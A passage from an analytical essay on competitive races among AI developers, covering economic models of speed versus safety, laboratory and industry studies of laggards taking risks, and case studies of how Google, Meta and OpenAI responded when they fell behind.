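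If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its closest rival would drop every precaution to overtake it. A team that is behind can therefore make the race more dangerous without winning. The table shows the chance of disaster for an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

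| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, more rivals and more information both raise the risk, and less enmity lowers it considerably. With five teams that know nothing, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

The conclusion about information depends on teams being unable to leave the race. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the opposite case, where a team that learns it is far behind gives up and the risk falls, much as in Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when small differences in performance have a larger effect on the chance of winning. That fits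 the calculation above, where a gamble made sense because second place was worth nothing.

An optimizing laggard may also be more careful than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

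Two papers from 2026 model firms that are closer to commercial developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

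That can be rational if letting a rival win would be worse. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a developer without a catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If a rival wins, the developer faces the same risk without the prize, so the expected value is −20. It would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but if somebody will, it is better off trying to be first. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. It would also explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it, without assuming that the firm is a coalition with separate, unreconciled goals, as Cyert and March do.

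In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. Past the critical number of firms, it makes a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a race between two or three developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that commitment devices can help. If one firm can convincingly promise to be slower and more careful, its rivals slow down too. A firm chasing a social target might also slow down, since a slower rival lowers the target.

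*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, analyzes when a company will release a model too early. Each of two firms can deploy its AI now, or test it for one period and then decide whether to deploy it. An unsafe model that reaches the market causes an accident, after which the firm withdraws it. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market if its model proves safe.

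Suppose two developers compete in a market worth $1 billion a period. Their models have the same flaws, with a 20% chance of being unsafe, and testing would reveal any flaw. An accident costs a firm $5 billion if it alone has deployed, or $2.5 billion if both have. The first to deploy keeps 80% of the market in the second period. Each developer's expected profit depends on both firms' choices.

| This developer | If its rival tests | If its rival deploys now |
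|---|---|---|
| Tests | $400 million | $160 million |
| Deploys now | $440 million | $300 million |

The developer earns more by deploying now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore deploy and earn $300 million each, although each would have earned $400 million if both had tested. If the first firm to deploy kept only 70% of the market, deploying alone would earn it $360 million, less than it would earn if both tested. Each firm would then test if it expected the other to test. If it expected the other to deploy, it would deploy too, because deploying would earn it $300 million and testing only $240 million. Choi and colleagues call this second case a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

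An outsider could easily mistake that fear for a response to a missed target. They differ in timing, because an optimizing firm hurries when it expects a rival to release a model, while a firm responding to a shortfall hurries after the release. Companies often know roughly when a rival's model is due, so the difference may be hard to see in practice.

Competition can also make firms too slow in this model. If testing is unreliable and the two firms' AI models have the same flaws, each firm has a reason to let the other deploy first and learn from any accident. A laggard would learn this without taking the risk itself. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and finally neither deploys at first, even if they coordinate. Racing is more likely when the first firm to deploy has a bigger advantage and when the AI models are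 more alike.

Danger can discourage racing even among firms that care only about themselves. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms facing a common risk of disaster can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. They also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

### Predictions that differ

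The two theories make different predictions in cases where a target matters but the prize and the odds of winning it do not. The table compares a firm that follows a target with a simple optimizing firm, and gives an extra assumption that would make the optimizing firm behave like the one that follows a target.

| Situation | Firm with a target | Simple optimizing firm | Assumption that removes the difference |
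|---|---|---|---|
| Its score crosses a target that affects neither prize nor odds | Behavior changes sharply there (a kink) | No change | Managers earn a bonus for reaching the target |
| It does worse than its own past, but its odds of winning stay the same | Searches more | No change | The bad result shows that its methods are poor |
| It meets the target while more research would still pay | Relaxes | Continues | Managers have better uses for their time |
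| It fails for years and the gap stays the same | Its target sinks and it gambles less | Keeps gambling or quits | Failures show that the gambles rarely work |
| It has idle cash but no better projects | Does more research | No change | Outside money costs more than its own |
| It is close to bankruptcy and its owners have limited liability | May become cautious | Gambles | Managers lose their jobs if it fails |

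Limited liability, in the last row, means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested, so lenders bear any further loss. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and must repay $9 billion next year. If it chooses a safe plan, it still has $10 billion and its owners keep $1 billion. If it gambles, it ends up with either $16 billion or $2 billion, with equal probability. The gamble loses $1 billion on average, but the owners keep either $7 billion or nothing, an average of $3.5 billion. A firm that maximizes its owners' profit therefore takes the gamble, while managers who focus on the survival point choose the safe plan because it is certain to cover the debt.

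The third row applies only while more research would still be worthwhile, because an optimal stopping rule also ends a search at a threshold. The fourth row is probably a weak test for AI developers, since a trailing firm that compares itself mainly with the leader may never lower its target.

Economists can reply that a rich enough optimizing model reproduces most of the behavior in the table, as the last column suggests. This reply is strongest for a firm's response to its own past results, because no developer knows its true chance of winning, and a disappointing AI model is evidence about its methods, its staff and its next model. Outsiders can't hold a firm's odds of winning fixed while its results change, but experimenters can, which is one reason for laboratory tests such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

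The reply is also strong for idle cash, because outside money usually does cost more. It is weaker for the kink. If managers change course at a certain score because their bonus depends on it, they may be optimizing, but somebody still chose that score as the line between success and failure. Unless the board had a good reason to choose it, the optimizing model explains the managers' behavior but not the board's choice. Researchers can also look for such a bonus. If no contract, loan or group of customers depends on the score, a kink there is good evidence for the behavioral theory.

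An added assumption should also predict something else. Suppose a developer has stopped gambling on long shots after four years in fifth place. If it stopped because they kept failing, a promising new method should make it try again. If it stopped because it had lowered its target to fifth place, it will probably ignore the new method while it stays fifth, and start searching when it drops to sixth.

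## Experiments and industry studies of races

Experimenters set the rules of a race, so they can calculate what an optimizer would do. Researchers who study real industries and tournaments have to estimate the prizes and the odds, but the competitors they observe have far more at stake.

### People in a simulated AI race

In the experiment closest to AI, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, each chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the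 prize if they were tied.

Unsafe development also earned a participant 1.4 points more per round than safe development, whatever the other participant did. But a winner who had been unsafe could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had been unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

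Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. Both predictions failed. Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at either level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people did not play as their original model had predicted, and that group chose unsafe development significantly more often, 64% of the time.

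The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048). If a participant who was level chose unsafe development 50% of the time, one who was a step behind would choose it 57% of the time, and one who was a step ahead 43%. The model controls for each participant's first move. Without that control, the estimate is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

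The effect also changes sign after a participant's own unsafe move, when the estimates imply that each step of lead raises the log-odds of an unsafe move by 0.17. More than half of all moves were unsafe, so this reversed relationship applied to most decisions. In a simpler model with a single effect of position for everybody, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe (0.106, just short of significance). The data as a whole therefore don't show that laggards took more risk, but they don't rule it out either. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who favor them tend to get ahead, which could hide a real response to falling behind.

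The opponent's last move predicted behavior better. An unsafe move by the opponent raised the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. The registered analysis in the supplement is less clear, with coefficients of 0.282 for the opponent's move (p = 0.057) and −0.286 for position (p = 0.064). That analysis gives each pair of participants its own baseline, which removes whatever the two had in common and may therefore remove a habit of copying each other.

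### Why an optimizer would also be unsafe when behind

Under the rules of this race, only winners and participants who tie can suffer a setback. A participant who is sure to lose therefore gives up 1.4 points a round by developing safely and gets nothing in return.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and both players know that the fifth round is the last. One player has been unsafe once and the other never has, so the safer player is half a step behind. The table gives each player's expected points for the whole race.

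| Choice in the last round | If the other plays safe | If the other plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard plays safe | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Laggard plays unsafe | 49.3 | 5.6 |
| Leader plays safe | 93.6 | 49.3 |
| Leader plays unsafe | 81.9 | 81.6 |

The laggard does better by being unsafe whatever the leader does. The leader does better by being safe if it expects the laggard to be safe, and by being unsafe otherwise. So an optimizer would respond both to its position and to what it expects its rival to do. The rival's last move is an obvious guide to its next one. Real participants didn't know which round would be the last, which weakens these incentives but doesn't remove them.

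When the maximum risk is 90%, losing can be better than winning. Two players who always choose the unsafe move can expect 6.8 points each. A player who starts with a safe move against a rival who is always unsafe, and then copies the rival's moves, stays half a step behind, never faces a setback, and can expect 16.6 points.

The experiment can thus test whether laggards cut safety, which both theories allow, but it cannot test any of the predictions on which the theories differ. One small change that would help is to show some participants the average progress of earlier players, a number that affects neither the prize nor the odds. If participants below that average then cut safety, it would be good evidence that they had adopted the average as a target.

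The results do count against the idea that players optimize perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han solved a reduced game with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent after a safe or an unsafe start. With a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, optimizers would end up always playing unsafe, but people played safe in more than a third of the rounds. A missed target doesn't explain this extra caution.

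### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared the people in this experiment with seven language models that played the same race. The second column of the table shows how often people and six of the models were unsafe in the first five rounds. The last two columns show how much a statistical model relied on the opponent's last move and on the gap between the players to predict the next choice.

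| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of opponent's last move | Weight of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices almost exactly as often as people did, but its choices depended far less on what its opponent did. Claude Opus 5 played against a copy of itself, and both copies made unsafe choices in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when the risk was high. It appears to respond to its opponent's last move only because that move mostly reflected the level of risk.

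People also differed more from one another than the copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar games and found eleven patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the 340 people whose games they compared, while the 60 games by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Instructions about risk affected the models' choices much more than people's own taste for risk affected theirs. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than avoided it, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the correlation between measured taste for risk and unsafe choices was −0.015.

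Races with three to five players show how hard it is to measure the effect of falling behind. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When its instructions gave it a strong taste for risk, the order reversed, with 50% unsafe when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because a player who is often unsafe moves faster and so takes the lead. Comparing leading and lagging AI developers would raise the same problem, since a company may be ahead because of risks it took earlier.

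These games are weak evidence about either theory of the firm. A player can't respond sensibly to a gap it has miscalculated. Pham and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22% of the time. They did not run the full set of comprehension tests on the seven models they compared with people, so some of those models may have had similar trouble.

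### Patent races in the laboratory

Economists have also run experiments on how hard laggards work. In *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, Zizzo (2002) had participants play Harris and Vickers's multi-stage race. In that model, an optimizing leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Participants mostly did not behave this way. Leaders invested no more than close followers, and changes in the gap did not affect investment in the way the model predicts. The race also did not become a monopoly as the gap widened.

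Zizzo's experiment is a fairer test of optimizing than industry data can provide, because the participants played the game that the model describes. The failed prediction therefore cannot be explained by supposing that knowledge accumulates differently or that borrowing is expensive. But the result only mildly supports the behavioral theory, because the theory predicts that followers search more than leaders, and Zizzo's followers merely failed to slow down.

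The results of a more recent experiment, reported in Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), were closer to the optimizing prediction. The experiment built on the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a small lead can decide the race. In each round, two players chose no, low or high effort, and effort always added to their knowledge. If both made an effort, each also learned something from the other. In equilibrium, both players choose high effort when level, and a player two or more points behind gives up.

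Participants in Kassab and Xie's race made the most effort when they were level, less when they were leading and least when they were behind. This contradicts the simple claim that a shortfall leads to more effort. Participants also came closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, so inexperience probably explains some of the effort that laggards wasted early on. Chance may explain why Zizzo's result was different. Progress in his race was uncertain, so a laggard could hope to catch up by luck, whereas a laggard in Kassab and Xie's race could catch up only if the leader reduced their effort.

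Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues on competition between firms that sell products while they innovate. Stronger competition made neck-and-neck rivals invest more and laggards invest less. If AI developers respond similarly, stronger competition would speed up the companies near the top of a ranking and discourage those further down.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, studied races that continue after somebody wins a prize, which makes them more like the contest for first place on a leaderboard. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether competition continues or one player stays permanently ahead. Participants' strategies changed far less than predicted, and in most versions of the race a leader became entrenched.

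The finding matters for policy because if people respond weakly to changes in payoffs, a fine meant to change a laggard's calculation may have less effect than one would predict by assuming that people optimize. People who follow rules of thumb would be expected to respond weakly. However, Kassab and Xie report that Breitmoser and colleagues could explain most of the behavior with a model of players who optimize but make random mistakes, and who make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. Insensitivity to the game's rules therefore doesn't prove that people were following targets.

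### Disk drives and drugs

Makers of computer disk drives competed for years to store more data in the same space, and this storage density was a public measure of who was ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more. The result held when he controlled for technological opportunities, limited access to finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

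This is what we would expect if a rival's better drive creates a shortfall. But Lerner points out that the pattern also fits the optimizing models of the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader has less to gain because its new product replaces its own old one. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year from the best drive, a laggard earns $20 million, and a better drive would earn its maker $150 million. The new drive would add $50 million a year to the leader's earnings and $130 million to the laggard's.

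Igami (2013) used an optimizing model of the same industry from 1981 to 1998 to estimate how much this replacement of a firm's own sales mattered. Established firms adopted new technology later than newcomers, even though they had lower costs and good reason to move first. The loss of their existing sales could by itself explain at least 51% of the delay. The model assumes that firms optimize, so it can't show that they did.

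Lerner found weaker effects among firms that made drives for their own computers, and at times when there were many newcomers. An optimizer would have less reason to respond to any one rival in these situations. But a firm that makes drives for itself might also not treat other firms' drives as its target, so this result doesn't distinguish between the theories either. A better test would compare each disk-drive maker's rate of improvement with its own past rate. A firm that had slowed down but was no further behind its rivals would have missed its historical target while its odds stayed much the same.

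Release timing may be a simpler explanation. The firm with the best drive has often just released it, so its next improvement may be a while away, whereas a laggard's next model may be due. The laggard would then seem to respond to falling behind even if every firm kept to a fixed schedule. The same explanation could apply to AI developers, which take turns in the lead partly because they release models at different times.

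In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) found little sign of a race in drug research. They used internal data on individual research programs from ten large pharmaceutical companies. Companies' spending on the same kind of research was only weakly correlated, and a company's own research tended to be more productive when its rivals had made discoveries. Spending seemed to depend more on each company's existing strengths and on scientific opportunities.

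This counts against both theories as accounts of drug research, since an optimizer in a race should respond to its rivals' spending and a firm with a social target should respond to their results. The likely reason is that several companies can profit from drugs for the same disease, so drug research is less of a race than one would expect from the patent system. Building a research program also takes years, and a company that responded to every rival's success would never finish one. AI developers can respond faster, but they too can learn from their rivals' published work, so a rival's success partly helps them.

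### Speed and quality in structural biology

Evidence on whether racing lowers quality comes from research on the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists deposit the structures they work out in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, together with measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures to compare projects that had looked more or less important before anyone finished them. Those that had looked more important attracted more competition, took less time and produced lower-quality structures.

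To test whether important proteins are simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depend less on publishing first. The link between a project's promise and its quality was weaker for these scientists, which suggests that competition was the cause.

Of the studies of real competitors here, this one is the most relevant to safety margins, because extra weeks spent checking a structure resemble extra weeks spent testing a model. It supports the optimizing explanation, in which people hurry because a rival may finish first. It provides little evidence about shortfalls, since scientists often don't know who is ahead until somebody publishes. If the threat of losing a race is enough to lower quality, an AI developer may cut its testing while it is still ahead.

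### Weightlifters and quiz champions

Weightlifting gives an unusually direct measure of risk, because athletes announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier lift scores higher if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. It compares the same athlete at different points in the same competition. The table shows how much more weight an athlete attempted at each rank than when in first place.

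| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Risk therefore rose from first to sixth place and then fell. Beyond 17th place, it was about the same as for the leader. An athlete's rank depends partly on earlier attempts, and when Genakos and Pagliero allowed for this, the difference between first and sixth place grew to at least 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

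The pattern fits optimizing behavior fairly well. The increase between third and fourth place is larger than between most neighboring ranks, and only the top three win medals. An athlete far down the ranking has little chance of catching up and so has little to gain from a gamble. The shifting-focus model also predicts that risk first rises and then falls, but in that model the fall comes from fear for survival, and low-ranked weightlifters face no obvious threat comparable to bankruptcy.

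The jump below third place could still come from a target, since a medal is a natural aspiration as well as a prize. A rank that matters to athletes but brings no reward would be a better test. If athletes aimed for the top ten, for example, they should take more risk in 11th place than in 10th. But they attempted slightly less weight in 11th place, 0.64 kg above their first-place level, compared with 0.77 kg in 10th. This is only weak evidence against the behavioral theory, because athletes may not care about the top ten.

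Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders did worse under pressure. An athlete was at least 10% more likely to complete a lift of a given weight when in sixth place than when in first. Neither theory of the firm predicts this. If research teams react the same way, a leader could lose its lead even when no laggard has gambled.

The *Jeopardy!* Tournament of Champions, which Boyle and Shapira studied, comes closer to distinguishing between the theories. Before the last question, contestants see everyone's score and secretly bet some of their money on their own answer. In the traditional format, the winner of each first-round game advances to the semifinals, along with the four highest-scoring losers from all the games.

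Suppose a leader has $20,000 and her nearest rival has $14,000. If the rival bets everything and answers correctly, he will have $28,000, so the leader must bet at least $8,001 to be sure of winning with a correct answer. If she bets $8,001 and answers wrong, she will have $11,999, which might not be enough to reach the semifinals. If she bets nothing, she may lose the game, but her $20,000 will almost certainly be enough. An optimizer who only wants to reach the semifinals bets nothing, while a contestant whose target is first place bets $8,001.

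Boyle and Shapira found that leaders focused on their aspiration point, which suggests they made the larger bet. This would be some of the best evidence that people pursue a target even when the prize doesn't require it. But only the winner of a semifinal advances, so an optimizer would also protect first place there. Contestants may also value winning a televised game for its own sake. And the finding is about leaders, whereas the argument about AI developers mostly concerns the firm that is behind.

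### Comparing these competitors with AI developers

In a World Economic Forum article (2017), Genakos likened the weightlifters to a drug company that is behind in a patent race and turns to riskier projects. The comparison is reasonable for the choice between a safe project and a gamble. It is much less useful for search, because athletes and participants in experiments already know their options, while Cyert and March's theory is mostly about finding a solution.

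Laboratory results are often criticized for their small stakes, and a prize of £2 is small. The weightlifting results partly address this objection, because the athletes had careers to lose and still took more risk when they were just behind the leaders. Their ranks don't translate directly to AI developers, since sixth place among 25 athletes is within reach of a medal, while sixth among six frontier developers is last. But developers, too, probably take the most risk when catching up is possible but unlikely without a gamble. Whether a developer is in that position depends on how far behind the leader it is and how fast the leader is improving.

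Disk-drive makers are the closest match to AI developers, because they were companies with laboratories, customers and a public measure of technical progress. The main difference is that an AI leader loses less by replacing its own product. A customer who has just bought a disk drive may not need another for years, but an AI subscriber who switches to the same company's new model keeps paying. Rivals also release new models so often that an AI leader would soon lose some of its old model's sales anyway. An optimizing AI leader therefore has less reason to hold back than a disk-drive maker had, and Lerner's finding that laggards innovate more may not apply.

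The stand-ins in these studies differ most from AI developers on safety. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a player can escape the risk by losing, whereas an AI developer in last place can still release a model that causes an accident. This difference should make a lagging developer more careful than the participants were. But participants who took risks also bore the whole loss from a setback, while much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the company. That should make every developer, leading or lagging, less careful than someone playing for their own money.

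## What AI developers did when they fell behind

An AI developer that falls behind has more choices than a weightlifter or a participant in an experiment. It can hire a new team, cancel projects, hold back a model or release one early, and these choices affect different kinds of risk.

### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had already built similar chatbots but had not released them. Google concluded that it was behind from ChatGPT's popularity rather than a benchmark score. It brought its founders back into planning meetings, set up a faster process for approving AI products, and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Two months later it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

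When Google launched Bard, it probably increased its risk mainly by accepting a thinner safety margin. Google already had the technology, so the launch was less uncertain than trying an untested research method, and its advertising profits would have kept a failure from bankrupting it. This fits Greve's distinction between developing an innovation and launching it, since a shortfall should make managers more willing to launch what they already have. An optimizing firm would have done much the same, because ChatGPT threatened Google's income from search.

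Google's defense of search may also have contributed to its next shortfall, in coding agents (AI that writes software with little supervision). A DeepMind employee quoted in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* said that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it was protecting search from ChatGPT.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception, and the dispute over its customized entry on Arena made the reception worse. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI laboratory. It reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more.

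This widened the range of likely outcomes, because Meta was relying on a new team that had never built a model together. It did little to threaten Meta's survival, since $14.3 billion is about a tenth of the company's planned capital spending for 2026. Audia and Greve's results for large shipbuilders suggest that a company this far from its survival point would respond boldly. The drug companies that Keil and colleagues studied also looked outside their own organizations when they missed their main goal. But at the same time, Meta narrowed its efforts, cutting about 600 jobs in its AI division that October. An optimizing firm that believed its old team couldn't catch up might have made all of these choices.

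There is little sign that Meta cut its safety margin. The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out a year after Llama 4, a long gap for a company trying to catch up. Fortune reported that safety experts had criticized Llama 4's brief model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Muse Spark had a separate safety report, but this is weak evidence of better testing. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines the Muse Spark report among others, argues that such documents are serious only if a reader can trace each safety claim back to a measured behavior and forward to the remaining risk.

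Shao reports that by September 2026 a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked above all of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis index. The gamble seems to have worked, though one success is little evidence of how likely it was to work.

### OpenAI's two code reds

Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in a December 2025 memo, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health products so that staff could improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo. He said at the time that he expected the code red to end in January.

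OpenAI's response was close to a textbook case of problemistic search, because a shortfall set it off, staff looked for remedies in the product that had lost ground, and Altman expected it to be temporary. OpenAI put off new ventures to improve something it already sold, which probably lowered the variance of its outcomes, although delaying advertising also delayed revenue. The effect on its safety margin is harder to judge. A frontier model takes longer than ten days to develop, so GPT-5.2 must have been nearly finished when Altman wrote the memo. The alarm could have brought the launch forward, but the dates aren't enough to determine whether OpenAI shortened its tests.

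The timing slightly favors the behavioral theory. An optimizing firm that anticipated Gemini 3 would have moved its staff before the release, unless the model was better than the firm had expected.

In March 2026, OpenAI's executives again told staff to treat the company's position as a code red, this time because Anthropic was winning business customers with its coding tools. OpenAI dropped side projects to concentrate on coding and business users. Threat rigidity predicts this narrowing, but it also predicts that a company will fall back on what it knows best. OpenAI, whose main strength was a consumer chatbot, instead moved toward Anthropic's strength. An optimizer short of chips might also have cut side projects in favor of customers who pay well. The cuts should have reduced OpenAI's risk of ruin, as expected of a startup that depends on investors. Their effect on safety testing is unknown.

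Within about four months, OpenAI responded first to a shortfall in its benchmark rank and then to one in business sales. This fits Cyert and March's account, in which managers deal with one missed goal at a time.

### Google in 2026

Google soon lost the lead it had won with Gemini 3. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had put the company back in "catch-up mode", according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters account that draws on seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development. Coding was one of Google's weakest areas. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* cites a report that some DeepMind employees were allowed to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

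From the start of the year, Google moved researchers' time and computing power toward coding. By April it had a coding team that directly involved co-founder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's technology chief. That month, as Anthropic previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model, Brin gave a speech to hundreds of employees urging DeepMind to move faster. He had no executive post, but Cai reports that he used his influence to steer resources toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or help to build their successors. He told employees that better coding was a step in that direction.

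In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the next flagship model would arrive in June. But internal tests showed that the model still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, and by August Google had delayed it by two months. According to Shao, Google discarded some candidates because they improved too little on Flash, its line of small, fast models. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) notes that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the expected flagship, never came out. Meanwhile, Google released four Flash models in 106 days, the last two only three weeks apart.

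On August 5, Google announced that Kavukcuoglu would take over leadership of DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who would become its chair. Gemini's two original technical leaders, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to found a startup. The next day, staff learned that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to Google's corporate side.

Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of partners on September 30 and released it to everyone on October 13. By November 18 it had released three more Gemini 4 models, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). One of them, Carbon, took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in late October.

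### Gambling and narrowing at Google

Brin's push for self-improvement looks the most like a gamble. Each model could speed up the development of the next, but if the push failed, Google would have used scarce chips on work that did little for its flagship. This raised the variance of Google's outcomes without putting its survival in much doubt. But other leading developers were also using AI to build AI, so Google may have been imitating its rivals more than gambling. In Cabral's model, a laggard that copies the leader's path doesn't catch up.

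The August reorganization fits threat rigidity better. Staw and colleagues proposed that threatened organizations let fewer people make decisions, and Kavukcuoglu now had the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. The laboratory had once encouraged side projects, and staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to Gemini. Google did not immediately tell them whether that research would continue.

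Other facts fit the theory less well. Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier, before Google gained the lead in November 2025 and later lost it. Google had also been reducing DeepMind's independence since it bought the laboratory in 2014. Some centralization would probably have happened even if Google had not fallen behind.

Staw and colleagues also expected dissent to grow in a group that blames its troubles on its own faults. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees told Axios in July that morale was poor, and some said it was because they felt one step behind. Others blamed Google's contract with the Pentagon, which is unrelated to the race. Google denied that low morale was holding back its models and said fewer AI staff were leaving than a year earlier.

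The reorganization may also have been a way to settle a conflict over chips. Google's cloud division sells computing power that DeepMind wants for research, and senior leaders there expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the dispute. In Cyert and March's theory, managers can leave such a conflict unresolved for years, but a visible shortfall in performance gives them a reason to put one person in charge of the decision.

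Neither gambling nor rigidity explains why Google delayed its flagship. By Greve's reasoning, Google should have been more willing to launch, yet it discarded models it could have released. It may have done so because its target was the frontier, and a flagship that trailed its rivals' models would only have confirmed that it was behind. An optimizing firm might also have waited, because a large model that barely improves on Flash uses scarce chips without attracting many customers.

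A simpler explanation for the Flash models is that trying to improve a small model takes less computing power. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, and each attempt to improve a model takes 5 units for Flash or 25 for the flagship, with a 20% chance of success. If the company uses all its computing power on Flash, it can make 20 attempts and has a 99% chance of at least one improvement. If it uses it all on the flagship, it can make only four attempts and has a 59% chance. In Cyert and March's theory, managers look for easy remedies first, so they would start with Flash. But after four releases, the latest Flash model was still 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra at the end of September, by Artificial Analysis' measure.

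Google presented Flash as a strategic choice rather than a fallback. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* described the May decision to lead with a small model as part of a plan to supply AI to products that have billions of users, instead of only chasing benchmark scores. Google did have commercial reasons to do this, since demand for its models was growing quickly and it was short of chips. But it had also spent months trying to build a flagship, which Pichai had promised for June. Turing Post rejected the idea that Google had deliberately left the race for AI agents, because the company was spending heavily and moving researchers into that work.

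### Google's safety margin

Google seems to have been more careful with Argon than with earlier models, even though it was behind. It first gave the model only to trusted cybersecurity defenders, took part in the American government's voluntary pre-release process, and said it would expand access after more testing. It made the model generally available 13 days later. On the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

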